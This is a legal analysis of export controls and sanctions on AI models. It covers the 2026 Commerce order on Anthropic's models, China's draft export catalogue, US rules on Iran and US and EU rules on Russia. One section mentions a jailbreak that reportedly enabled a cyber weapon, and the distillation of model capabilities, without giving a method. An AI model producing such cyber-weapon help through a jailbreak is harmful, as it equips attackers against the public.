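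Commerce's most interesting argument would be that access that allows distillation transfers a model's abilities over time, even though no file moves. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument because it has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs extract its models' capabilities this way.

The essay in Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy to ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model count as a release. The deemed export rules do not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

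The analogy works well for users inside the United States but is much weaker for users abroad. The exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends a controlled program to another country exports it whether or not anyone reverse-engineers it. The analogy also depends on how hard extraction is. Reconstructing source code is slow and imperfect, whereas distillation is largely automatic and becomes more attractive as the target model improves.

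Even so, the distillation argument does not support Commerce's order, which forbade foreigners to ask even one question. A handful of prompts cannot reproduce a model. A rule aimed at distillation would limit the volume of queries, or require providers to watch for networks of accounts asking systematic questions.

Rozenshtein considers a control on the weights alone, but it would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, including researchers the company might need to fix the flaw. He also argues that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology, which goes further and avoids the problem of release. If BIS controls a tool for conducting cyberattacks, a model that writes instructions for using that tool has plainly released them to the foreign user who asked.

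This is probably the government's strongest legal theory, but it applies only to some answers. It does not cover a reply about Portuguese verbs, or one that repeats a publicly documented software flaw, because the EAR exclude published information. Rozenshtein concludes that to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The Harvard essay objects that the department named the two models but never mentioned their outputs or said which controlled items those outputs might help to build. Answers that nobody has requested yet also closely resemble potential access.

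Anthropic had a possible argument, since the EAR exclude software that is widely available to the public. Nobody can download Fable, so the exclusion seems to help only if Commerce insists that using the model amounts to receiving it. Anthropic can then reply that it had already released Fable to the public. Providers' terms of service weaken this reply because they usually restrict what customers may do with the answers, and the reply would not work for a model with restricted access.

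The legal theories that best fit the regulations support a much narrower order. A control on weights would have been fairly conventional, and a control on certain cyber outputs would have been arguable. A ban on all foreign use depended on the claim that access is itself an export, which had the least support in BIS's earlier practice.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government has not published its evidence. The fullest account of its reasoning came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw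 the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. It described a narrow technique that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. The government had known of them before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. Programmers ordinarily make such requests, and someone has to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so filters for cyber misuse are hard to design.

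In July, Kessler faced questions about the episode at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

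Without the test results, it is hard to tell which account is right. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. This made some observers suspect that the order was a punishment. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. If Sacks is right, the danger was real, but American criminals could use a jailbreak just as well as foreign ones. An export control could stop Americans only by accident, as this one did because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

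Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar in an essay days before the letter arrived.

BIS can send an is-informed letter in an afternoon, in private, and without explaining the technical standard that the company failed to meet. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that have no entry yet, and publish the technical thresholds it is worried about. Developers would then know in advance whether a new model needed a license.

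Kessler seemed content with the existing arrangement. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The legal argument over releases therefore matters even if BIS never sends another letter, because a company that doubts BIS's authority may still prefer not to challenge it over its newest product.

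### Reopening access

Commerce loosened the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees work with the model. It did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, the consumer model.

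The exemption made the rule workable because Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality. It only had to know which organization an account belonged to, and the organization knew its own staff. This works for a few large institutions with contracts, but not for a consumer product, where the provider may know a customer only by an email address.

Access for other users returned around July 1. S&P Global writes that Commerce partially reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. The July 6 issue of *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade-promotion center (深圳市商务发展促进中心), instead listed the order as revoked.

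Foreign governments had little say in this. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, quotes European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission also took the episode as another reason for Europe to depend less on foreign technology. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access to both models while evaluating them, although it was among the users best placed to judge whether the jailbreak was serious.

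On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose maker of drafting and case-management software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The company had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model and its answers were informational materials, a claim more familiar from sanctions law. Anthropic did not join the case.

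Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion, reports that the suit ended after Anthropic's foreign customers regained access, so the judge never had to decide. An order of this kind does most of its damage in the first days, but if the government withdraws it within three weeks, a future customer's lawsuit is likely to be moot before a court reaches the merits.

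### China's draft catalogue

In July, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that China's commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls on AI models. On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biotechnology and solar power. Restricted technologies need a license to be exported, and prohibited ones cannot be exported. The ministries took comments until November 15 and do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

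The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that BIS had used;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The ranking test can catch a strong model that took little computing to train, which BIS's approach can miss. But the test is hard to apply because rankings differ between benchmarks and a model may leave the top ten within weeks. The draft leaves exporters to decide whether their technology is on the list.

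Other conditions depend on the training data. Models trained on "important data", a legal category in China, are restricted, and those trained on the more sensitive "core data" are prohibited. Technology for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, is also restricted above certain thresholds, for example if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, finish within twice the time a single agent takes, and reach 85 percent consistency. Results on these measures depend heavily on which tasks the tester chooses.

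According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, falls below that line but is in the global top ten. Most of these models would still fall outside the controls because the ministries exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release. The exclusion covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full weights DeepSeek published under a permissive license, and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

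A company that wants to release a restricted model openly in future will need a license, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically. BIS's entry exempted open models altogether. The Chinese license requirement gives the government advance notice of major releases, and officials could presumably withdraw the automatic approval later.

The ministries also answered the question that Commerce had left in dispute in June. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster, a ministry spokesperson said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines meets this test, but serving it to foreigners through an API (the interface that other programs use to send it prompts), an app or a website does not. A Chinese company that puts the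 model on its own cloud servers abroad needs a license but can get one automatically.

This is roughly the line that BIS drew for cloud software before 2026, except that the ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Those versions do send some weights abroad, so the ministry must have decided that a slimmed-down copy is not worth controlling. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when excluding hosted access, which leaves some doubt about hosted access to prohibited ones.

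China probably exempted hosted access because its AI companies want foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft catalogue as a move to limit transfers of technology that matters in the rivalry with Washington. The catalogue would not stop a foreign lab from distilling ERNIE 5.0 through its API, because it excludes hosted access.

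The draft seems more concerned with companies that leave China and take their technology with them. 荣 connects it to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's investment regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

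A temporary registration duty reflects the same concern and took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreign party become its owner or controller. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Exporters must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The duty also covers deals already under way.

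## Iran: a ban on all services with a general license for online communication

Unlike China's draft catalogue, US sanctions on Iran cover hosted models, because they bar Americans from supplying Iran with any service. OFAC permits some services through general licenses, and the most important one for internet companies covers online communication. An American AI company that wanted to serve ordinary Iranians would need its product to qualify under that license.

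### The ban

Section 560.204 of eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* bans supplying any goods, technology or services to Iran or its government, either from the United States or by a US person anywhere. The ban dates from May 1995.

Under section 560.410 (eCFR, *Provision of services*), the ban covers services performed on behalf of a person in Iran and services whose benefit is otherwise received there. An American provider therefore can't avoid the ban by answering prompts from Iran at a data center in Frankfurt. OFAC presumes that the benefit of any service for Iran's government is received in Iran, so the ban also covers services for an Iranian embassy in Paris. It does not cover services for an Iranian student who lives in Toronto and uses them for her own coursework.

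The ban covers even advice. In September 2026, an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 in a case that mainly concerned management consulting for a large Iranian software company, according to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026).

Indirect supply is harder to judge. An American may not sell a service to a customer in a third country if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is meant specifically for Iran or will be built into something that goes exclusively or predominantly to Iran. Suppose a company in Dubai builds a travel app on an American model. If nine in ten of the app's users are in Tehran and the model's provider can see this, the provider is probably breaking the ban. If one user in fifty is in Iran, the provider can argue that the app does not go predominantly to Iran. A cautious lawyer would not rely on that argument, though, because the regulation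 gives these cases only as examples of a wider ban on indirect supply.

Americans also may not approve, finance or facilitate a foreigner's transaction that would be illegal for an American. This makes it risky for an American AI company to refer Iranian customers to a foreign partner.

### How the license grew

OFAC made the first large exception for internet services in March 2010, to support the free flow of information to individual Iranians. According to OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), the original section 560.540 let Americans supply free, publicly available services and software for personal communication over the internet. General License D added paid services and some hardware in May 2013.

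OFAC's *General License D-1* (2014) replaced General License D in February of that year and still covered only "personal communications". The word "personal" was awkward for companies because it depended on what their users were discussing. An email provider can't easily tell a message to a cousin from a message to a supplier, and it was unclear whether the license covered workplace messaging at all.

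OFAC dropped the word "personal" in September 2022, when *General License D-2* replaced D-1. Two days earlier, the Iranian government had cut off the internet for most of the country during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police. U.S. Treasury (2022) explained that companies would no longer have to verify that communications were personal, and that OFAC's licenses in other programs already worked this way. Keeping the condition and expecting companies to look at their users' messages would have defeated the purpose of a license meant to protect Iranians from surveillance.

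D-2 also updated the list of examples. Besides chat, email, social networking and web browsing, the list names collaboration platforms, video conferencing, online games, e-learning platforms, automated translation, web maps and user authentication. The license covers cloud services that support any of these or anything else the Iran regulations permit. Treasury said it added some of the tools, including maps and translation, because they have communication functions and often come bundled with services that were already allowed.

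In May 2024 OFAC moved the terms of D-2 into the regulations as a new version of section 560.540.

### What the license allows and what stays barred

An American company can now offer Iranians messaging, email and video calls, free or paid, without applying for a license. It can also supply antivirus programs, mobile apps and tools for getting around censorship, including virtual private networks (VPNs). Downloaded software must have a low classification under the EAR, usually EAR99 or the code for mass-market encryption software, but this condition does not apply to services.

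In a distinction that matters for AI, OFAC explains in its FAQs that the license covers productivity suites and desktop publishing programs, because they enable communication, but not enterprise management software. An Iranian shopkeeper may buy a word processor from an American company, but not a payroll system.

Several things remain barred:

- paid services for the Iranian government, which may receive only services that are publicly available at no cost;
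- services for other blocked persons;
- commercial-grade internet connections, such as dedicated lines with guaranteed quality;
- web hosting for commercial entities in Iran, and domain names for the government or blocked persons;
- anything that needs a license under part 744 of the EAR, the part on forbidden end users and end uses.

The 2024 version is somewhat looser than D-2, which had barred domain names for anyone in Iran. The authorization for services does not apply if the provider knows or has reason to know that they are intended for the government or anyone else blocked under the Iran regulations. This softens strict liability a little, because a provider that unknowingly sells a video-calling account to a ministry official who signed up as a private person can still rely on the license. The license protects the provider less if the customer belongs to the Revolutionary Guards,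 the military force that OFAC has also blocked under its counterterrorism program, because the license does not override other programs.

Getting paid is a separate problem. American banks may process payments for licensed services, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account, so a subscriber in Shiraz would generally have to pay through a bank in another country. Many consumer companies would not arrange such payments for so few customers.

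### The computing limit on laptops

The license also covers laptops, tablets and other personal computers, but since June 17, 2024, only those with an "adjusted peak performance" of at most one weighted teraflop. The US Department of Commerce's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that Commerce introduced this measure in April 2006 to rate computers for export control. It is the number of trillions of calculations a machine can do per second on 64-bit numbers, multiplied by 0.9 for specialized vector processors and 0.3 for others.

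A laptop processor with eight cores, running at 4 gigahertz and doing 16 such calculations per core in each cycle, reaches about 0.5 trillion a second. Its rating is about 0.15, well below the limit. With the lower weight, a machine needs more than 3.3 trillion calculations a second to exceed the limit.

OFAC said it was concerned that somebody could connect many personal computers into one powerful machine. The limit makes this harder but does not prevent it, because it applies to each device and not to the number of devices. It is also a poor measure of usefulness for AI, because it is based on speed with 64-bit numbers and AI mostly runs on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A computer that is fast at AI work could therefore fall under the limit, though the license's classification requirements may still exclude it.

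OFAC set no equivalent limit for cloud services. If the license covers hosted models, an Iranian with a permitted laptop could use a model running on thousands of chips that nobody may ship to Iran.

### Cloud providers and their customers

Many American cloud companies have no Iranian customers but host services that Iranians use, such as the Dubai travel app. Under a strict reading, the ban on indirect supply would require these companies to investigate the users of every app on their servers.

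A cloud provider may rely on the general license in section 560.540 if it checks two things about its non-Iranian customer, using "information available to it in the ordinary course of business". The customer must not be blocked, apart from the exception for free services to the Iranian government, and its product must be of a kind that the license or another part of the Iran regulations permits. OFAC generally does not expect the provider to find out who the final users are or what they do with the product.

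For example, if a European company uses American servers to offer Iranians a VPN or a news website, the cloud provider does not have to check whether a particular Iranian is using it to communicate. If the company offers payroll management software instead, OFAC expects the provider to consider whether hosting it would violate the ban.

OFAC's answer does not define "ordinary course of business." The natural reading is that a provider must use what it already learns by running its business, such as the customer's name, billing country and product description, and perhaps a support ticket that mentions users in Tehran. It does not have to send out questionnaires or inspect the customer's data. If the Dubai company has registered its product as a travel app, the provider can judge from that whether the product fits the general license.

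This standard works differently for a company that hosts an AI model. A conventional cloud provider usually doesn't read what passes through its servers, but many AI companies scan prompts for misuse. Those prompts may then be information the company has in the ordinary course of business, even when they come through a customer's app. Under this guidance, a company that monitors prompts would be responsible for more than one that deliberately avoids looking at them. OFAC probably did not intend that, since it wrote the guidance for hosting companies.

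### Would an AI product qualify?

OFAC does not appear to have said whether section 560.540 covers AI chatbots. A provider has to argue from the examples in the license and from OFAC's answers about other products.

The license arguably covers consumer chatbots. It already covers automated translation, in which a machine writes the text, and e-learning platforms, and people use chatbots for both translation and learning. People also use chatbots to draft letters and summarize documents, much as they use the productivity suites that OFAC has approved.

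A chatbot is hard to fit under the license, which covers services "incident to the exchange of communications", because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is not communicating with another person. The provider could argue that the same is true of someone looking at a web map, but Treasury treated maps as a companion to communication services, and a general-purpose chatbot is a product in its own right.

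OFAC's rule on bundles is a bigger obstacle. If a software package contains some programs that qualify and some that don't, the license covers only those that do. A chatbot can't be split this way, since the same model translates a letter and plans a company's payroll. A translation or tutoring service that refuses other requests would have a much stronger claim to the license than a general assistant. The exemption for information in the Iran regulations probably does not cover a general assistant's answers either, because it excludes material that does not yet exist at the time of the transaction.

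If a chatbot does qualify, an Iranian ministry could use the free version, because it is publicly available at no cost, but not the paid one. Allowing free services makes sense for email, where OFAC presumably did not want companies to search millions of free accounts for officials, but it makes less sense for AI if the free version is good enough to help a weapons engineer.

The case that the general license covers a coding assistant is weak. The license allows OFAC to grant specific licenses for other activities that support internet freedom, and one example OFAC gives is exporting certain software development tools to Iranians who want to build anti-censorship apps. Those exporters would not need to apply if the general license already covered development tools. A separate Iran license for publishing expressly excludes services for developing software. An Iranian programmer might also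 upload her own code to the assistant, and section 560.540 does not authorize Americans to import Iranian-made software or host it in an app store. OFAC could apply the same reasoning to code on an AI company's servers, though the reasoning is weaker when the company only reads the code and returns an answer.

Whether an AI provider can offer a developer a raw API depends on what the developer builds. A Turkish company that uses the API to translate messages in a chat app is the kind of customer that OFAC's cloud guidance describes, so the provider can probably serve it even if some users are in Iran. The guidance does not describe a Turkish company that sells payroll software to Iranian factories. If the developer is in Iran, the guidance does not apply. The provider would then have to know that the developer's project supports a permitted activity, and few providers would try to establish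 that for a self-service account.

Export controls can also override the general license. Commerce based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, and section 560.540 does not authorize anything that needs a Commerce license under part 744. So even if OFAC had declared that chatbots qualify, the letter would have excluded Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the general license for as long as it applied to them.

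### Blocking more than the law requires

Companies that are unsure what the license covers often block the whole country, which cuts off lawful services too. They do this because Iranian customers bring in little money and OFAC has penalized companies over Iranian users.

*403 Forbidden* (McDonald et al., 2018) measured how often websites refuse visitors by country. The study requested the 10,000 most popular sites from thousands of connections in 177 countries and looked for the refusal pages that large content-delivery and cloud companies show to blocked visitors. These pages made it possible to distinguish deliberate blocking by the site from censorship by the visitor's government. Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia had the highest rates of blocking, and financial sites were especially likely to block visitors from those countries, probably because of US sanctions.

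The method misses sites that refuse visitors in other ways, or that let them browse but not open an account. It also can't show how much of the blocking was unnecessary, since a bank that refuses Iranians may be obeying the law. The measurements predate D-2, which made more services lawful.

In December 2018 the workplace-messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it had linked to sanctioned countries, including Iranians who lived elsewhere and had only visited Iran. It had wrongly treated old IP addresses as proof of where people lived. Slack apologized and said it would block access only while a user was in a sanctioned country.

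In 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, blocked accounts in Iran from private projects and paid features but let them keep using public projects. In January 2021 GitHub announced that OFAC had granted it a specific license to restore the full service, after about two years of effort. GitHub had lawyers and a strong argument about the free flow of information. A small company with a few hundred Iranian users would be unlikely to spend two years on an application, so its users would stay blocked.

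Blocking by internet address also lets many people through. Iran's government filters many foreign sites, so a large number of Iranians already use VPNs. Section 560.540 allows American companies to supply these VPNs, which get users past both the Iranian government's filters and American companies' own blocks. A provider that checks only addresses cannot count these users, because they appear to be in other countries, such as Germany or the Netherlands.

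### Cuba and occupied Ukraine

OFAC uses much the same approach for other embargoed places. The rule that created the first Iranian license also created a similar one for Cuba (OFAC 2010), and in May 2024 OFAC updated the Cuban license with modern examples such as video conferencing and automated translation. It issued a license for internet-based communications in Crimea in 2015, after Russia's annexation, and another for the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk in February 2022, the day the United States embargoed them. The Ukrainian regions are harder for providers to handle than Iran or Cuba because the embargo covers only part of a country. An internet address is much weaker evidence of a region than of a country, and a connection in Crimea may run through a Russian network and look like any other Russian connection. A company that wants to be safe has to block more of Russia or Ukraine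 than the embargo covers, or rely on billing addresses and phone numbers.

### The 2026 suspensions

OFAC can withdraw a general license quickly, as it did in 2026. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that, according to Steptoe's *Treasury launches new broad Iran sanctions initiative and expands secondary sanctions risk* (2026), offered a possible path to broader sanctions relief. On August 24 Treasury reversed course with a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) indefinitely suspended five general licenses for Iran, citing attacks on American partners in the Middle East, Iran's rebuilding of its weapons programs and its conduct in the Strait of Hormuz.

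The suspended licenses covered personal remittances, conferences, sports exchanges and two kinds of academic programs. People who relied on them had about two weeks to wind down. OFAC did not have to ask for public comment because the regulations involve foreign affairs. OFAC suspended several more licenses on September 8, mostly on aviation and shipping, according to its *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026).

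Neither list includes section 560.540, so American companies may still supply e-learning platforms to students in Iran. But one of the suspended licenses had allowed American universities to teach those students certain online courses, and the universities may no longer use the platforms to teach courses that depended on that license.

Two days after the second round, OFAC announced that it would presume denial of applications for specific Iran licenses, except where the law requires otherwise or in circumstances such as a risk to life. Most companies can therefore no longer expect to get a specific license as GitHub did. A company whose coding assistant falls outside section 560.540 can still apply, but it will probably be refused unless it can point to something like a medical emergency.

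The campaign was still running in late November, when OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) added more Iranian names to the sanctions list. In *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*, Davis Polk expects further suspensions if the conflict with Iran continues. OFAC has good reason to keep section 560.540, since suspending it would cut ordinary Iranians off from foreign email and messaging and so help their government isolate them. It could exclude AI services much more easily, with a sentence in its FAQs, because it has not promised in any published guidance that they are covered.

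## Russia: bans on named computing and AI services

US sanctions on Russia ban only the services the government has named, unlike US sanctions on Iran, which ban every service not covered by a license or exemption. An American company selling a new product to Russian customers therefore mainly has to check whether the product falls into a banned category. The European Union's sanctions on Russia also ban only named services, and in October 2025 it added access to hosted AI models to the list.

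The United States added Sberbank, a state-owned bank and one of Russia's leading AI developers, to its sanctions list in April 2022, so Americans may not sell it an AI model even if Treasury has not banned that service by name. Bans on named services matter for the many Russian customers that are not on the list.

### How the United States names a service

President Biden signed Executive Order 14071 in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), the order forbids Americans to supply anyone located in Russia with any category of services that the Treasury Secretary names after consulting the State Department. The order named no categories. OFAC adds them by publishing determinations, which run a page or two and need no new presidential order. It began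 in May 2022 with accounting, corporate formation and management consulting.

In September 2022 OFAC banned the supply of quantum computing services to Russia, effective October 15. Few organizations own a quantum computer, and outside researchers mostly use one by sending it jobs over the internet. BIS restricted exports of quantum computers to Russia at the same time, but an export rule does not stop a physicist in Moscow from running a program on a machine in New York. OFAC's ban covers that use because its definition of the services includes data processing and hosting related to quantum computing, as well as repairs. The ban came four years before BIS put limits on renting out AI chips.

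The determination of June 12, 2024, which took effect on September 12, concerns ordinary business computing. The G7 countries wanted to disrupt the Russian defense industry's use of Western IT systems. FinIntegrity described Russia at the time as particularly dependent on Western software for making military equipment and extracting energy. The determination bans IT consultancy and design, such as advising a company on which systems to buy or writing custom software for it. It also bans technical support and cloud access for two groups of programs:

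- enterprise management software, which includes programs for resource planning, customer relations, supply chains, business intelligence and project management;
- design and manufacturing software, which includes computer-aided design (CAD), computer-aided manufacturing and building information modeling.

In OFAC's (2024) examples, an American company may sell a Russian company a cloud subscription for electronic health records, but not one for resource planning. It may also provide internet access, domain name services and VPNs, and let Russians keep using free public web applications for email, spreadsheets and documents.

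The ban on technical support affects companies that already have the software on their own machines. A CAD program that a Russian factory installed in 2019 will keep running, but if the factory finds a bug, no American may send it a patch.

The determination has three exclusions. Americans may serve a company in Russia that a US person owns or controls, so the Moscow office of an American drug maker can keep its cloud accounting system. They may help a company that is not Russian-owned sell or close its business in Russia. They may provide services for software that the Commerce Department has authorized for Russia. A separate general license covers some IT services for agriculture and medicine, and another, similar to the one for Iran, covers internet communication.

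### How OFAC and BIS divide the work

BIS put license requirements on the same kinds of software when OFAC issued its determination, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes. Both agencies were needed because customers can either download a program or use it through a browser. BIS's rule applies when a Russian factory downloads an American CAD program, because the program leaves the country. BIS does not treat browser use as an export, so OFAC's ban covers it.

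The two rules also apply to different people. The EAR apply to an American CAD program even when a German reseller, which is not a US person, ships it to Moscow. OFAC's ban applies to an American engineer wherever she works, so it covers her if she fixes a German CAD program for a Russian customer while employed by a Dubai company, even though that software may be outside the EAR.

The exclusion for authorized software stops the agencies from contradicting each other. If Commerce has licensed a program for a Russian customer, the supplier does not need separate permission from OFAC to support it. For software that is not subject to the EAR, the supplier has to determine whether Commerce would have authorized the export if it were. Some companies therefore have to research the license status of a hypothetical export, but both agencies apply the same policy to each program.

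### Whether the American bans cover a chatbot

The June 2024 determination does not mention AI. Its ban on cloud access covers listed types of software, such as CAD programs and customer-relations systems, so it does not cover a general chatbot. It does affect an AI assistant built into a listed program, because the provider may not sell the subscription that includes it.

The ban on IT consultancy and design is harder to apply. OFAC's definition includes writing the code for an application, as well as giving expert advice on using information technology. An American freelancer paid to build an inventory system for a Russian retailer breaks the ban, but the retailer could get much the same code by describing the system to an American coding agent.

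The provider would argue that it sells a general tool and that the customer does the designing. OFAC supports this argument a little by excluding retail sales of off-the-shelf software from the consultancy category. The argument is good for a code-completion tool but weak for an agent that turns a one-paragraph request into a finished application, because the agent's customer has only described what she wants.

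Management consulting raises the same problem, because businesses ask chatbots for advice on strategy and staffing. OFAC took its IT definitions from a United Nations product classification written with human firms in mind. If OFAC interpreted those definitions by what a service does, a provider would have to judge each Russian company's account by the company's requests. OFAC could avoid this by naming AI services in a new determination, which would take less time than BIS took to write a rule on chip rentals.

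### The European ban on AI services

EU sanctions on Russia ban AI services by name. Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, which contains the EU's main trade restrictions on Russia, lists the services that Europeans may not provide. The nineteenth sanctions package, adopted on October 23, 2025, rewrote the article to add access to AI models, access to platforms for training and running them, high-performance computing and quantum computing (Council of the European Union, 2025). The recitals of *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2032* (Council of the European Union, 2025) justify the additions on the grounds that these services help to enhance Russia's "technological capabilities".

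The bans on AI and computing services applied from November 25, 2025. Companies had a month to end existing contracts, compared with three months for the EU's ban on enterprise and design software two years earlier.

The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of questions and answers updated on January 22, 2026, explains what the new categories cover. The AI category includes "the use of hosted AI models", meaning that the provider runs a trained model and the customer sends it prompts. The Commission's examples include language models, image and video generators, and specialized models for translation, voice transcription and writing code. The category also includes platforms on which a customer can train a model, adapt an existing one with its own data, or upload and run a finished model.

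The EU ban on AI services is much broader than the US and Chinese item-based controls on models. It has no threshold for training operations, parameters or benchmark rank, so it covers a small translation model as well as the most capable chatbot. Providers can apply the rule without testing anything. But the ban also withholds models less capable than those Russian companies can download for free, which does Russia very little harm. OFAC lists automated translation among the services Americans may offer to Iranians, while a European company may not sell it to a Russian travel agency.

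According to the answer on computing, the ban is meant to cut Russia off from "large-scale computational power", but its examples are smaller in scale and include renting out virtual machines or whole servers with graphics chips, and selling "computer time-share" on supercomputers. BIS's rule on chip rentals allows about 760 H100s' worth of computing per data center. The EU sets no minimum, so a Dutch company that rents one server with graphics chips to a Russian firm for a weekend appears to break the ban.

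Ordinary cloud services remain lawful. The Commission says they are not IT consultancy, which Article 5n also bans. A Russian company may therefore store its files or host its website with a European provider. It may not use cloud versions of enterprise, industrial design or certain banking programs, which a separate paragraph of the article bans.

It is less clear whether a European developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The phrase "access to models" could include a download, but all of the Commission's examples involve a provider that runs the model or supplies the platform. Publishing weights to the whole world is also hard to describe as a service to a Russian company. If the ban doesn't cover downloads, the EU's rule is almost the reverse of the American entry on model weights, which controlled copies of closed models but not hosted access.

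### Companies and private individuals

The EU's ban, in Article 5n, covers services to the Russian government and to organizations established in Russia. The Commission confirms that it does not cover services to natural persons. This exclusion was clearly the Council's choice, since another article in the same package bars cryptocurrency and several payment services to Russian nationals and residents as well as to companies.

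An engineer in Kazan may therefore use a French chatbot to plan her holiday or learn Spanish, but her employer is not allowed to buy an account. If she uses her own account to write code for her employer, the company benefits, and a court could treat this as indirect supply. The provider sees only a private customer. She would have trouble paying for a subscription, since Russian bank cards mostly do not work abroad, but a free account might be enough.

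OFAC's determinations cover anyone located in Russia, including individuals, although OFAC's examples of forbidden sales all involve Russian companies. A self-employed architect in Moscow who is not on a sanctions list and has no exemption or permit may not buy a cloud CAD subscription from an American company, but may buy one from a European company.

| Service and customer | United States | European Union |
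|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot for a Russian company | Not named, but some uses may count as consultancy | Banned |
| Hosted chatbot for a private person in Russia | Not named, but some uses may count as consultancy | Allowed |
| Cloud CAD program for a Russian company | Banned | Banned |
| Cloud CAD program for a private person in Russia | Banned | Allowed |
| AI chips rented to a Russian company | Not named; BIS controls exports of the chips | Banned |
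| Quantum computing for a Russian company | Banned | Banned |

Since the nineteenth package, EU providers have also needed a permit to supply the Russian government with any service that Article 5n does not already ban. Web hosting for a Russian ministry therefore needs a permit, while the same hosting for a Russian bakery does not. The requirement at first covered utilities for Russian embassies in Europe, but the Council relaxed it for embassies in April 2026.

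### Indirect supply

Both systems forbid indirect supply and take into account who ultimately benefits. OFAC, for example, lets an American company provide cloud-based building-design software to a Russian company's Kazakh subsidiary if the subsidiary has its own office, staff and business in Kazakhstan and does not pass the software on. If the Russian parent's employees use the subsidiary's account and phone the American company for help, the American company is breaking the ban.

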